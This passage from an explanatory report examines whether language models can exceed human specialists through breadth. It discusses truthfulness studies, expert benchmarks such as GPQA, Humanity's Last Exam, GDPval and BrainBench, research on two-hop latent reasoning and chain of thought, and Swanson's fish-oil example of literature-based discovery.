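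Models are also imperfect at working out who is writing. Andreas points out that learning an author's beliefs and goals is difficult when the text doesn't label them. In the example, if the chemist wrote 95% of the chemistry text, a model that ignored the earlier answers would get the chemistry question right 87% of the time instead of 32%. Some of a model's breadth may therefore come from predicting badly, and could shrink as prediction improves. I know of no test that measures the size of this effect in a big base model.

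The prompt can also describe a knowledgeable author. Lin and colleagues told a model that a Professor Smith had given the answers after careful thought, and showed it some truthful answers to unrelated questions. According to Andreas, this raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. Neither prompt contained the answers, so the model must already have had some knowledge that it didn't use by default. However, about 42% of its answers were still untruthful with the Professor Smith prompt.

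Later training can make the model consistently write as such an author. Developers may train it on example answers written by different people, but it learns to give them all in the voice of one helpful assistant. When the assistant answers a law question well, this is no reason to expect it to answer a chemistry question badly.

Joshi and colleagues tested how far this kind of training carries over from one subject to another. They took Alpaca, a model that already followed instructions, and trained it further on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, another language model judged 39% of Alpaca's answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Human judges rated fewer answers truthful, but their figure also rose, from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers instead lowered the language model's figure to 10%.

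Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. A quarter of the truthful examples worked as well as the full set, which suggests the training mostly changed which answers the model gave and taught it few new facts. But Joshi and colleagues warn that TruthfulQA has patterns a model could exploit, such as "no" often being the right answer. On a second set of common misconceptions, the score rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

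Researchers studied the mechanism in a much smaller model, trained on arithmetic written by simulated authors. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, so an author might use the addition symbol correctly or treat it as subtraction. Just before the model answered, classifiers could read both the true and the false result from its internal state, whichever kind of author it was imitating. If large models work the same way, one imitating the lawyer's bad chemistry may still have the chemist's answer available, and later training would only have to change which answer it gives.

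A second arithmetic experiment is less encouraging for specialists. When some authors were reliable about every symbol, the model learned to predict that a generally truthful author would be right about a symbol it had never seen that author use. It did not learn this when each author, like a specialist, was reliable about only two of the four symbols. The model had seen the true meaning of every symbol, but nothing connected the authors who were right. For the most reliable of the new authors, it even favoured the false meaning of the unseen symbol, because the most similar author in the training data had got that symbol wrong.

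Real lawyers and chemists have more in common than those simulated authors did. Both tend to write formally, cite sources and agree on many basic facts. Joshi and colleagues think models may use such shared features to group reliable writers. If so, a model could learn what an expert sounds like in general and apply it in any field. The arithmetic model was tiny and had a label for each author, so we can't tell from it whether large models do this.

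## How broad are current models when measured against specialists?

Researchers have given models the same questions as working specialists in the sciences, medicine and dozens of office jobs, and the best models now do well on most of these tests. Nearly all of those models had mixed training, and the main exceptions are the base models included in BrainBench, a neuroscience test.

### Exams written by experts

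GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working on one, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they noticed in hindsight. Skilled people from outside the field got only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on average.

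AI companies usually report scores on the Diamond set, which is 198 of these questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed that model's score as 96.0% and the scores of five older or rival models as between 92.6% and 95.3%.

The 96% and the 65% were measured on different sets of questions. The Diamond set contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so those checkers score 100% on it. Other experts would do worse. Insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), an unsigned web page and a weak source, puts PhD-level experts at 69.7%.

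Even so, GPT-6 Astra seems to beat typical specialists on their own subjects, unlike the model in the lawyer and chemist example. It meets the weak standard, and almost certainly the strong one for a test that spans three sciences. It also seems to beat a small team with one typical specialist per science, which would score about 65% to 74% if the team always deferred to the specialist in the question's subject. It can't beat the super-strong standard on the Diamond set, because the checkers answered every question correctly.

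*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is far broader, with 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 experts. The questions include how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports and which syllables in a line of a Hebrew psalm are closed. Contributors first tried their questions on the leading models of the time, and the organizers rejected any that the models could answer. About 13,000 questions remained from more than 70,000 attempts, and expert reviewers chose the final set from these.

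The first scores were therefore low partly by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 8.0%. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored its newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 74.2%. All three of these newer models had tools, which can include web search, so they may have looked up some answers.

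The main text of Phan and colleagues' paper gives no human score on the exam. *ReThinker* (2026) states that human experts average over 90%, but that figure is very unlikely to describe individuals attempting all hundred subjects. A model that scores 74% very probably beats any single person, and so meets the strong standard, but this is an inference without a human score to support it. A model can't meet the super-strong standard if the crowd includes the question writers, since each of them knew the answer to their own question.

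Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, has since replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions. In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Models with broad knowledge still make many errors. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports a best score of 54 (on a scale from −100 to 100) on a test of factual recall that also accounts for made-up answers.

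### Professional work in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compares models with professionals on finished pieces of work instead of exam answers. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. The tasks, which included making slide decks, spreadsheets and engineering drawings, took a professional an average of seven hours each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

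The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that graders judged as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so individual verdicts are noisy. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that the graders may also have recognized some of the models by their style.

GDPval compares the model with a different specialist in each occupation, so the model is in effect competing with a team that gives every assignment to the right member. By 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, was only slightly behind that team, and no single professional could be expected to do as well across all 44 occupations. Of these tests, GDPval comes closest to showing a model that is exceptional only in its breadth, although Claude Opus 4.1 was trained with a mix of methods.

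Newer results are harder to interpret. OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That difference doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

GDPval's occupations come from the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because they expect AI's impact to be concentrated in a few valuable fields. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 such fields, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scored 12% when GDPx launched in November 2026, according to Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*. Their choice of fields may well be better for tracking where AI will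 make money, but GDPval's wide range of occupations is more useful for measuring breadth. It is also hard to judge from the 12% score how models compare with specialists unless specialists attempt the same tasks.

### BrainBench: predicting experiments

Yudkowsky argues that a perfect predictor of scientific papers would have to know the results in advance. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The background and methods stayed the same. The task was to pick the real abstract in each of 200 pairs.

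The 171 neuroscientists in the analysis, mostly doctoral students, postdocs and faculty, were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66.2% among answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item they were answering. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the human average.

Luo and colleagues never asked the models which abstract was real. They measured how surprising each version was to the model, using a quantity called perplexity. If *L* is the average prediction penalty from the first section, then

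$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, so the test relies directly on the probabilities that imitation training improves. The test also always takes the more probable version instead of sampling between the two. A similar step let the chess models beat their demonstrators.

The base models included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Galactica, which was trained on scientific text. Base models did better than versions of the same models trained further for chat or instruction following, so reward training can't explain the result. Luo and colleagues suspect that training for conversation harms scientific prediction. BrainBench therefore belongs under "imitation alone", and it shows that fairly small models trained only by imitation can beat specialists at a specialist task.

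Several checks suggest that the models had not simply seen the abstracts before. The models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online as drafts, than on later ones. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts. When they showed the models only the sentences containing the altered result, accuracy fell sharply, so the models must have been using the background and methods too.

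The small model is relevant to breadth because it was trained on no law, chemistry textbooks or novels. Its advantage seems to come from training on far more neuroscience than any person could read. Neuroscience is a broad field, running from molecules to behaviour, and the models beat the experts in all five subfields tested. But nothing in these results suggests that a model needs training outside neuroscience to beat the experts.

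It is less clear that the models predict experiments the way a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, and concluded that language models are general pattern learners. An item's difficulty for people correlated only weakly with its difficulty for the models (0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another). Scientists also usually write an abstract's background after they know the result, so it may contain hints. The neuroscientists saw the same hints, but the models may be better at noticing them. Predicting an experiment that nobody has run could be much harder.

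The models' results on BrainBench clearly meet the weak standard. The 66.2% figure suggests that the models would also beat a panel that sent each question to someone who felt confident in the topic, but they might not beat a panel that voted. If every neuroscientist had a 63.4% chance of answering each item correctly and their errors were independent, a majority vote of eleven would be right about 82% of the time, slightly more often than the average model. Real experts share many of their mistakes, so a vote would probably do worse. Even so, models and experts are much closer on the medium standard than the 18-point gap between models and individuals suggests.

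### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In the Microsoft study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) claim that leading models "combine the generalist's range with specialists' depth". They tested this on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before naming a disease. A language model has the full case file and reveals only what was asked for. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never did, the model invents a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model grades the final diagnosis, and doctors who checked a sample mostly agreed with its grades.

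Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, for example, while another argues against the leading theory. Using OpenAI's o3 model, the system reached 79.9% accuracy with a budget for tests, and 85.5% when several such panels worked in parallel. The 21 human doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best of them got 41%. (The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304, but the AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases.)

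o3 had nearly all of its medical skill before anyone assigned it roles on the pretend panel. It scored 78.6% without the panel and 81.9% with a single panel and no budget limit, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The panel did cut the cost of tests considerably, and weaker models gained more accuracy from it.

The comparison was much less fair to the doctors than it appears from the headline numbers. All 21 were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. They worked alone and couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources. The ban was sensible because the published cases and their answers are online, but a doctor facing a puzzling patient would normally look things up or call a colleague. Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked the doctors to finish as many cases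 as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and ask whether an AI system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital team. Their study compares it only with individual doctors. The system meets the weak standard, and it meets the strong standard when compared with generalists working from memory. The study provides no direct evidence that the system has specialists' depth, because no specialist took the test.

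The 764 diagnoses come to about 14 per case, so one could calculate how often at least one doctor was right. If each doctor had an independent 19.9% chance, at least one would be right in about 95% of cases, well above the system's 85.5%. The true figure is probably far lower, since doctors who haven't seen a rare disease all tend to miss it. Comparing the system with an oncologist, a neurologist and an infectious disease doctor working together with a library would test the claim better, but would be much more expensive.

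### Why breadth is getting harder to isolate

This report's thought experiment assumes a model that is only at human level in each field, but leading models now exceed that level in many of the fields where tests exist. They score well above typical specialists on GPQA, and older base models have beaten neuroscientists on BrainBench. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, claims that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", though he is promoting his employer's product.

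Greater depth hides the contribution of breadth. Suppose the model scores $r_j$ in field *j*, and the best specialist there scores $S_j$. With $s_{ij}$ again standing for person *i*'s score, the model's lead over the best all-round individual is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j (r_j - S_j)}_{\text{depth}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j S_j - \max_i \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{ij}}_{\text{breadth}}$$

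A model that only matches the best specialist in every field has no lead in depth, so its whole lead is breadth. GPQA gives a rough estimate of the split between depth and breadth, using typical specialists instead of the best ones. A specialist who scores 65% in her own science and 34% in the other two averages about 44%. GPT-6 Astra scores 96%, which is 52 points higher. About 31 of those points are depth and 21 are breadth. The split is approximate because the 96% covers only the Diamond questions.

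The diagnosis study supports even less, because it has no scores from specialists. The system led the average doctor by 60 points or more, but we can't tell how much of that lead came from knowing every branch of medicine and how much came from outperforming specialists in their own branch.

Breadth and depth may also affect each other. A model could be better at neuroscience because it has read psychology, in which case some of its breadth would show up as depth. Luo and colleagues suggest varying a model's training text to test whether related fields help. That would isolate the effect far better than another comparison between a finished chatbot and a group of doctors, because reward training could have improved the chatbot's depth for reasons unrelated to breadth.

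### What exams leave out

These tests leave out much of what a specialist does. Phan and colleagues say that even a high score on their exam would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. In BrainBench, the test-taker chooses between two results, so the test doesn't measure the ability to think of an experiment worth running or to keep the cells alive long enough to finish it. Such laboratory skill matters a great deal in judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

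GDPval comes closer to real jobs, and a few of its tasks would take a professional several weeks. But it excludes physical work and tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or on talking to other people. Its instructions are also unusually complete, whereas at work, finding out what the client needs is often a large part of the task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context.

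Judgement is harder to score than knowledge. The diagnosis study included no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. The scoring also didn't account for whether a test would be painful or risky for the patient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but a lawyer who had the same trouble with clients would soon lose them, even if she knew the law well.

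## Can a model join facts that no single expert held together?

A model can, in principle, combine facts from several experts into an answer that none of them could have given. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization", or more plainly, "composition". In practice, the model's success depends heavily on whether it can write down the intermediate step.

### Three hidden numbers

Cunningham shows the principle with simple algebra. The answer to every question in his example is the total of three hidden numbers, each either added or subtracted. Suppose the numbers are 5, 2 and 1. Expert A has seen that all three add up to 8, and that the first minus the second plus the third is 4. Expert B has also seen that all three add up to 8, and that the first plus the second minus the third is 6. Someone then asks both experts for the first number minus the other two.

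A's two totals differ by twice the second number, so she knows that it is 2. The first and third must add up to 6, but she can't tell how much of that belongs to each. Cunningham assumes that people expect all the numbers to come from the same bell curve centred on zero, which makes an even split the best guess. A therefore settles on 3, 2 and 3, and answers −2. B works out that the third number is 1, guesses 3.5 for each of the others, and answers −1. The general rule is

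$$\hat w = Q^{\top}(QQ^{\top})^{-1}a$$

Each row of *Q* is a question the person has seen, written as +1s and −1s. The entries of *a* are the answers, and $\hat w$ is the person's estimate of the hidden numbers.

A model trained on what both experts wrote has three different totals for three unknowns, so it can find the numbers exactly. It can also answer the new question without finding them, by adding the answers to A's second question and B's second question and subtracting the answer to the question they share, which gives 4 + 6 − 8 = 2.

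| Who answers | Estimated numbers | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3, 2, 3 | −2 | 16 |
| Expert B | 3.5, 3.5, 1 | −1 | 9 |
| Average of the two answers | | −1.5 | 12.25 |
| Model trained on both | 5, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 |

The right answer, 2, is higher than either expert's, so no vote, average or choice between them could produce it. The model beats even the super-strong standard here, but the two experts would also get 2 if they shared what they know.

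This doesn't contradict the ceiling theorem, which is about questions the experts answered in the training text. Neither expert wrote about the new question, so the training penalty is the same whatever the model answers, and its answer depends on how it fills gaps in that text.

Cunningham's example assumes that the program fills the gaps perfectly. The program is given the fact that every answer is a sum of the same three numbers, and it makes the best possible estimate from the data. A real network has to learn that structure from the data. Cunningham says that most network designs generalize badly on questions with many features, though he thinks the kind used in language models has been remarkably successful.

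The example also works only if the experts say nothing about what they don't know. If they guessed instead, and the model learned the average of their estimates (3.25, 2.75 and 2), it would answer −1.5 to the new question and 2.5 to the question whose answer A knew to be 4.

### Two-step questions across experts

Abreu and colleagues tested composition in the fictional world from their work on selection. This time, each simulated expert knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. Each test question needed two facts from different clusters. For example, a question might ask which award the screenwriter of a certain film received, when one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award. Researchers call these two-hop questions, and call the entity that links the two facts, here the screenwriter, the bridge.

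The earlier factory question can take the same form. The chemist knows which by-product a process releases, the lawyer knows which substances are banned, and the by-product is the bridge between the two facts.

The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also gave it up to 80,000 two-hop statements, each using two facts that the same expert knew. These showed the model what a two-hop statement looks like without including any that combined facts from different experts.

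Abreu and colleagues report that the model learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the cross-expert questions correctly. Always naming the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added more two-hop statements. Writing the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-hop statements made no difference.

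Some of the 34% must have been lucky guesses. If the model had a 20% chance of guessing correctly whenever it failed to join the facts, it joined them on only about one question in six.

Even so, the model outperformed its experts, because each test question needed two facts and no expert knew both. If the experts had pooled their knowledge, they would have answered nearly every question correctly, since at least one of them knew each fact. In the example of the lawyer and the chemist, a model that joined the two facts only a third of the time, and was wrong otherwise, would score 27%, the same as either expert alone, instead of 81%.

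### Specialization leaves fewer examples of joining

Abreu and colleagues explain why extra two-hop statements help with an argument about simplicity. A learner could memorize every two-hop answer separately, or it could store the single facts and look up two of them in turn. Write $g(a,r)$ for the answer to a single question, such as who wrote (*r*) a certain film (*a*). The second method then computes

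$$f(a,r_1,r_2)=g\big(g(a,r_1),\,r_2\big)$$

This method needs one entry for each of the *F* single facts, plus a fixed cost κ for doing two lookups. Memorizing needs one entry for each of the *D* two-hop statements in the training text. If the learner prefers the simpler method, it will compose whenever

$$D \ge F + \kappa$$

Two-hop statements can easily outnumber single facts. If a text names ten people born in a town and gives five facts about the town, such as its mayor's name, it contains 15 single facts but supports 50 two-hop statements, because each person can be paired with each fact about the town.

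If five experts instead split the facts evenly, each knows two of the births and one fact about the town. Each expert can then state only two combinations, so the text contains ten in all. Because that is fewer than the 15 single facts, memorizing the combinations is now the simpler method.

As experts specialize more narrowly, a model has more separate facts to combine but fewer examples of people combining them. This is a problem for the view that a broad imitator will become superhuman by combining what specialists know, because the most valuable combinations would be between fields that hardly overlap, where such examples are scarce.

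Real networks also seem to compose facts less readily than the argument implies. The fictional world had about 54,500 single facts and 80,000 two-hop statements, so composing should have been simpler than memorizing the statements unless the composing mechanism added more complexity than 25,500 stored entries. Yet the model still got about two thirds of the cross-expert questions wrong. Either networks don't tend toward simple methods in quite the way the argument assumes, or two lookups in a row are unusually hard for them. Studies of how models store facts suggest that the lookups are at least part of the problem.

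### From a "curse" to a set of conditions

Press and colleagues (2023) had already named the problem the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both component questions. Abreu and colleagues report that the gap in that study did not shrink as models got larger. Their own model had a gap of roughly 66%.

Yang and colleagues (2024) studied each step separately by changing the question and checking how the model's recall changed. Their results, as Abreu and colleagues summarize them, suggest that larger models are better at recalling the first fact but not at using it to reach the second.

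Tests with real facts are hard to interpret because a model may have seen the final answer in its training text. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it may answer Yoko Ono because her name often appears near the song's title, without first identifying the performer as John Lennon.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training, since a model could answer those without joining any facts. On the remaining questions, the best models joined two facts without writing out the intermediate answer 80% of the time when that answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. A single score for "two-hop reasoning" is therefore rather misleading. The difference could also matter for technical work, where the link between two fields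 is often a number, such as the measured concentration that connects a chemist's result to a legal limit. Models may handle such a number more like a year than a country.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorized answers by inventing the facts. They trained four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the marriages and birthplaces of made-up characters. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned both kinds of fact. When allowed to write the spouse's name first, they were good at working out where Russ's spouse was born, but when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

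Lack of practice doesn't easily explain the failure, because the training included complete examples for 450 other couples, with the two-hop question answered both directly and step by step. *The Two-Hop Curse*, as the first version of the paper was called, stated flatly in its subtitle that models trained on the two links fail to learn the connection.

The revised version is more careful because the models succeeded in some variations of the experiment. Llama 3 8B could sometimes join two invented facts without writing out the steps when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also join an invented fact to a real one. In 17 versions of this test, the researchers trained it on different kinds of invented fact, such as the favourite programming languages of imaginary people, and then asked questions such as who created a certain person's favourite language. On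 average, it answered about 20% of the questions correctly. It had learned only about 65% of the real facts it needed, so it joined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it had both.

These conditions suggest that combining facts across fields will be difficult. If nobody has connected a chemist's fact with a lawyer's, the two are probably in separate documents, and the models did worst when the facts were separated. Facts that share a document are easier to join, but its author may well have noticed the connection already. However, Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that facts learned in a short extra round of training may differ from facts learned during the original training. A model that has read about a real substance in thousands of contexts might connect it more easily than it connects Russ and Hay.

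### Where the second fact gets lost

A language model passes text through layers in a fixed order. To answer a two-hop question without writing out the intermediate step, it has to find the bridge in an earlier layer and use it to look up the second fact in a later one. If the second fact is stored too early, the model has already passed that layer by the time it finds the bridge.

Bad ordering can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly through the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models did much worse than that. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed.

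They suspect that the bridge takes the wrong form. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns whom Russ married, but it learns to start from "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal form of the name that the model uses to produce the output may be useless as an input.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found good evidence for a mismatch of this kind. They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Every fact appeared on its own, but 5% never appeared in a two-hop example. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions whose first fact came from that 5%. When the second fact came from that 5%, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training continued.

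The model had usually found the bridge by the fifth layer. The later layers could then use it to find a second fact if two-hop examples had trained them to look up that fact. If the fact had appeared only on its own in training, the earlier layers had already found the answer, so the later layers had learned only to turn that answer into the right output.

If large models work the same way, whether a model can judge the factory silently depends on how people have written about the ban. If they have applied the ban to many substances and processes, the model may be able to apply it to a newly reported process. If the ban appears only in a list of regulations, the model may be unable to use it silently, even though it can recite it.

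This could explain why the model in Balesni and colleagues' work could combine an invented fact with a real one as the second step, but not two invented facts. They found this difference surprising and left it for later work. People often mention a programming language's creator when they write about the language, so the original training may have given the model practice at using such facts as a second step. It had no such practice with Hay's birthplace.

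Zhang, Wang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by sending the text through the same layers twice. On the second pass, the model can look up the second fact with the layers that learned it. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop example, and it reached 84% when neither fact had appeared in one. With real facts from Wikidata, accuracy was 79% in the first case and 66% in the second.

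*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains a model's hidden intermediate steps directly, and reports accuracy similar to written reasoning on questions that require joining two facts. Joining facts without writing out the steps therefore seems to be hard because of how developers usually build and train models, and imitation doesn't rule it out. Older models' failures are also a poor guide to the newest systems. GPT-6 Astra appears able to answer some multi-step questions without writing out any steps, although its mixed training makes it hard to say why.

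### Writing out the middle step

Abreu and colleagues trained their model to use chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer. The model named the bridge first, so it answered the award question with the screenwriter's name and then the award. Its accuracy on cross-expert questions rose from 34% to over 60%.

They point out that writing down the intermediate answer turns a problem of combining facts into one of selecting the right expert. Once the screenwriter's name is on the page, a single expert can answer the remaining question about that person's awards. In the factory example, the model writes down the by-product as a chemist would, then answers the second part as a lawyer would. The by-product's name enters the model's first layer like any other word, so the model can look up the second fact in the way it originally learned it.

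Chain of thought may also help because writers tend to discuss closely related things together. Abreu and colleagues cite several works that found it essential for multi-step questions, including *Why think step by step?* (2023), by Prystawski, Li and Goodman, whose subtitle attributes reasoning to "the locality of experience". A chemistry text may describe the process along with its by-product, and a legal text may list the by-product among banned substances, but few texts mention both the process and the ban. A model that writes out the by-product can use these two familiar connections instead of jumping straight from the process to the ban.

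Some of the best evidence about large base models comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026). Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with up to eight billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of ordinary text. He tested them on a two-hop question with every necessary fact in the prompt, so they didn't have to recall anything from training. The prompt listed the birth years of three people and, for each of three other people, named one of the first three who was born in the same year. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group.

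Almost all the models scored within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The best models, with eight billion parameters, scored about 50%, but mixing in 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

The same models were almost perfect at a one-step version of the task, in which the prompt stated the answer directly. If a model writes out the bridge, a two-hop question becomes two one-step questions. Allen-Zhu similarly describes chain of thought as turning hard reasoning over facts stored inside the model into easier reasoning over facts on the page. He recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in training, because he thinks it is hard for later training to create a basic skill that the base model lacks.

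A model can learn to write out its steps by imitation alone, since people do so in textbooks, proofs and worked examples. Abreu and colleagues' model learned from examples that named the bridge, without any reward for correct answers. The person who demonstrates the method doesn't need to know both of the fields that a new question combines. A chemist solving a pure chemistry problem can still show a model how to use one answer to find the next. Reinforcement learning has also shaped this kind of reasoning in today's chatbots, so their successes are harder to credit to imitation.

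Even when a model writes out the steps, it can still fail to combine facts it knows. Abreu and colleagues' model knew the single facts almost perfectly, so it should have scored close to 100% on two lookups in a row, but it scored only about 60%. Errors also become more likely as chains get longer. A model that is right 90% of the time on each step and never catches its mistakes will complete two steps correctly 81% of the time and five steps only 59% of the time.

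The test questions also specify which facts to look up. A question about "the award received by the screenwriter" of a film makes it clear that the model should find the screenwriter first and then the award. An inspector who asks whether a factory broke the law mentions neither the by-product nor the ban, so the model has to work out that it should look for them. Someone trying to make a discovery may not even know there is a question to ask. A model could get every two-hop question right and still miss connections that nobody had pointed out.

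### Combinations that can't have been copied

Researchers can rule out copied facts by inventing a world. With skills, such as using a metaphor or writing in rhyme, simple counting can do much the same job. The number of ways to choose *k* skills from a list of *N* is

$$\binom{N}{k}=\frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

A list of 1,000 skills contains about 500,000 pairs, but more than 8 trillion sets of five. A trillion tokens of training text, the amount Allen-Zhu used for most of his models, would make 20 billion passages of 50 tokens each. Even if every passage demonstrated a different set of five skills, the text would cover about 0.25% of the sets. Passages that used more than five skills would cover more, but a harder test could require larger sets, and going from five skills to six multiplies the number of sets by about 166.

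A model that combines five randomly chosen skills well is unlikely to be copying a passage that already combined them. If it keeps succeeding on new random sets, copying can't explain most of its successes. This argument works even when nobody outside the company that trained the model can see the training data.

However, this shows only that the combination is new to the model, and a person might produce it too. Language models readily write Shakespearean sonnets about particular episodes of television shows. A good poet who had watched the episode could probably write one too, though it would take her far longer, so Cunningham's suggestion that arguably no human could do this seems too strong.

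Some combinations also require very little joining. A model asked for a short passage with a metaphor, a statistic and a joke could put each in its own sentence, which would take little more than selecting them. A sonnet that tells a story is harder, because the same words have to fit the metre and tell the story.

Languages are a more convincing example, because the model has to state in one language a fact it learned in another. Cunningham cites research showing that GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, although Catalan made up only about 0.02% of its training text. He infers that it could give answers in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knows. The evidence doesn't show this, since millions of people speak Catalan and many of them are specialists. But the model had only 35 million words of Catalan to learn from, so it had probably learned many of the facts in other languages.

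Cunningham also suggests that a model could translate between two languages even if nobody speaks both. That would be a clear case of joining skills that no single demonstrator had. When he wrote the essay in 2023, he knew of no explicit test of this, and he hadn't come up with a clear-cut question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

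## What do people gain when one person, not a team, knows several fields?

A person who knows both law and chemistry can notice when a fact from one field bears on a fact from the other. A lawyer and a chemist could make the same connection by talking, but they have no reason to meet unless somebody already suspects that their facts are related. If a model can notice such connections on its own, it could sometimes find ones that no team would, using only ordinary specialist knowledge.

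### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, believed that published papers imply valuable conclusions that nobody has drawn. He called them "undiscovered public knowledge". For example, researchers in one field might publish evidence that A affects B, and researchers in another might publish evidence that B affects C. If neither group reads the other's journals, nobody concludes that A might affect C.

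Swanson's best-known example comes from *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes go into spasm. According to *EpiphaNet*, Swanson looked up papers on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had thicker blood and stiffer red blood cells. He then looked for papers on those blood properties whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's. Some of them reported that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.

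*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds a second link through platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. Platelets clump together more in people with Raynaud's, and EPA, a fatty acid in fish oil, reduces the clumping. Swanson, who had no medical training, suggested that fish oil might help these patients.

Three years later, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported a double-blind trial of 32 patients. Some had primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, and others had secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease. One group took 12 fish-oil capsules a day and the other took 12 olive-oil capsules. The researchers then exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The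 researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of 11 patients with primary Raynaud's who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit.

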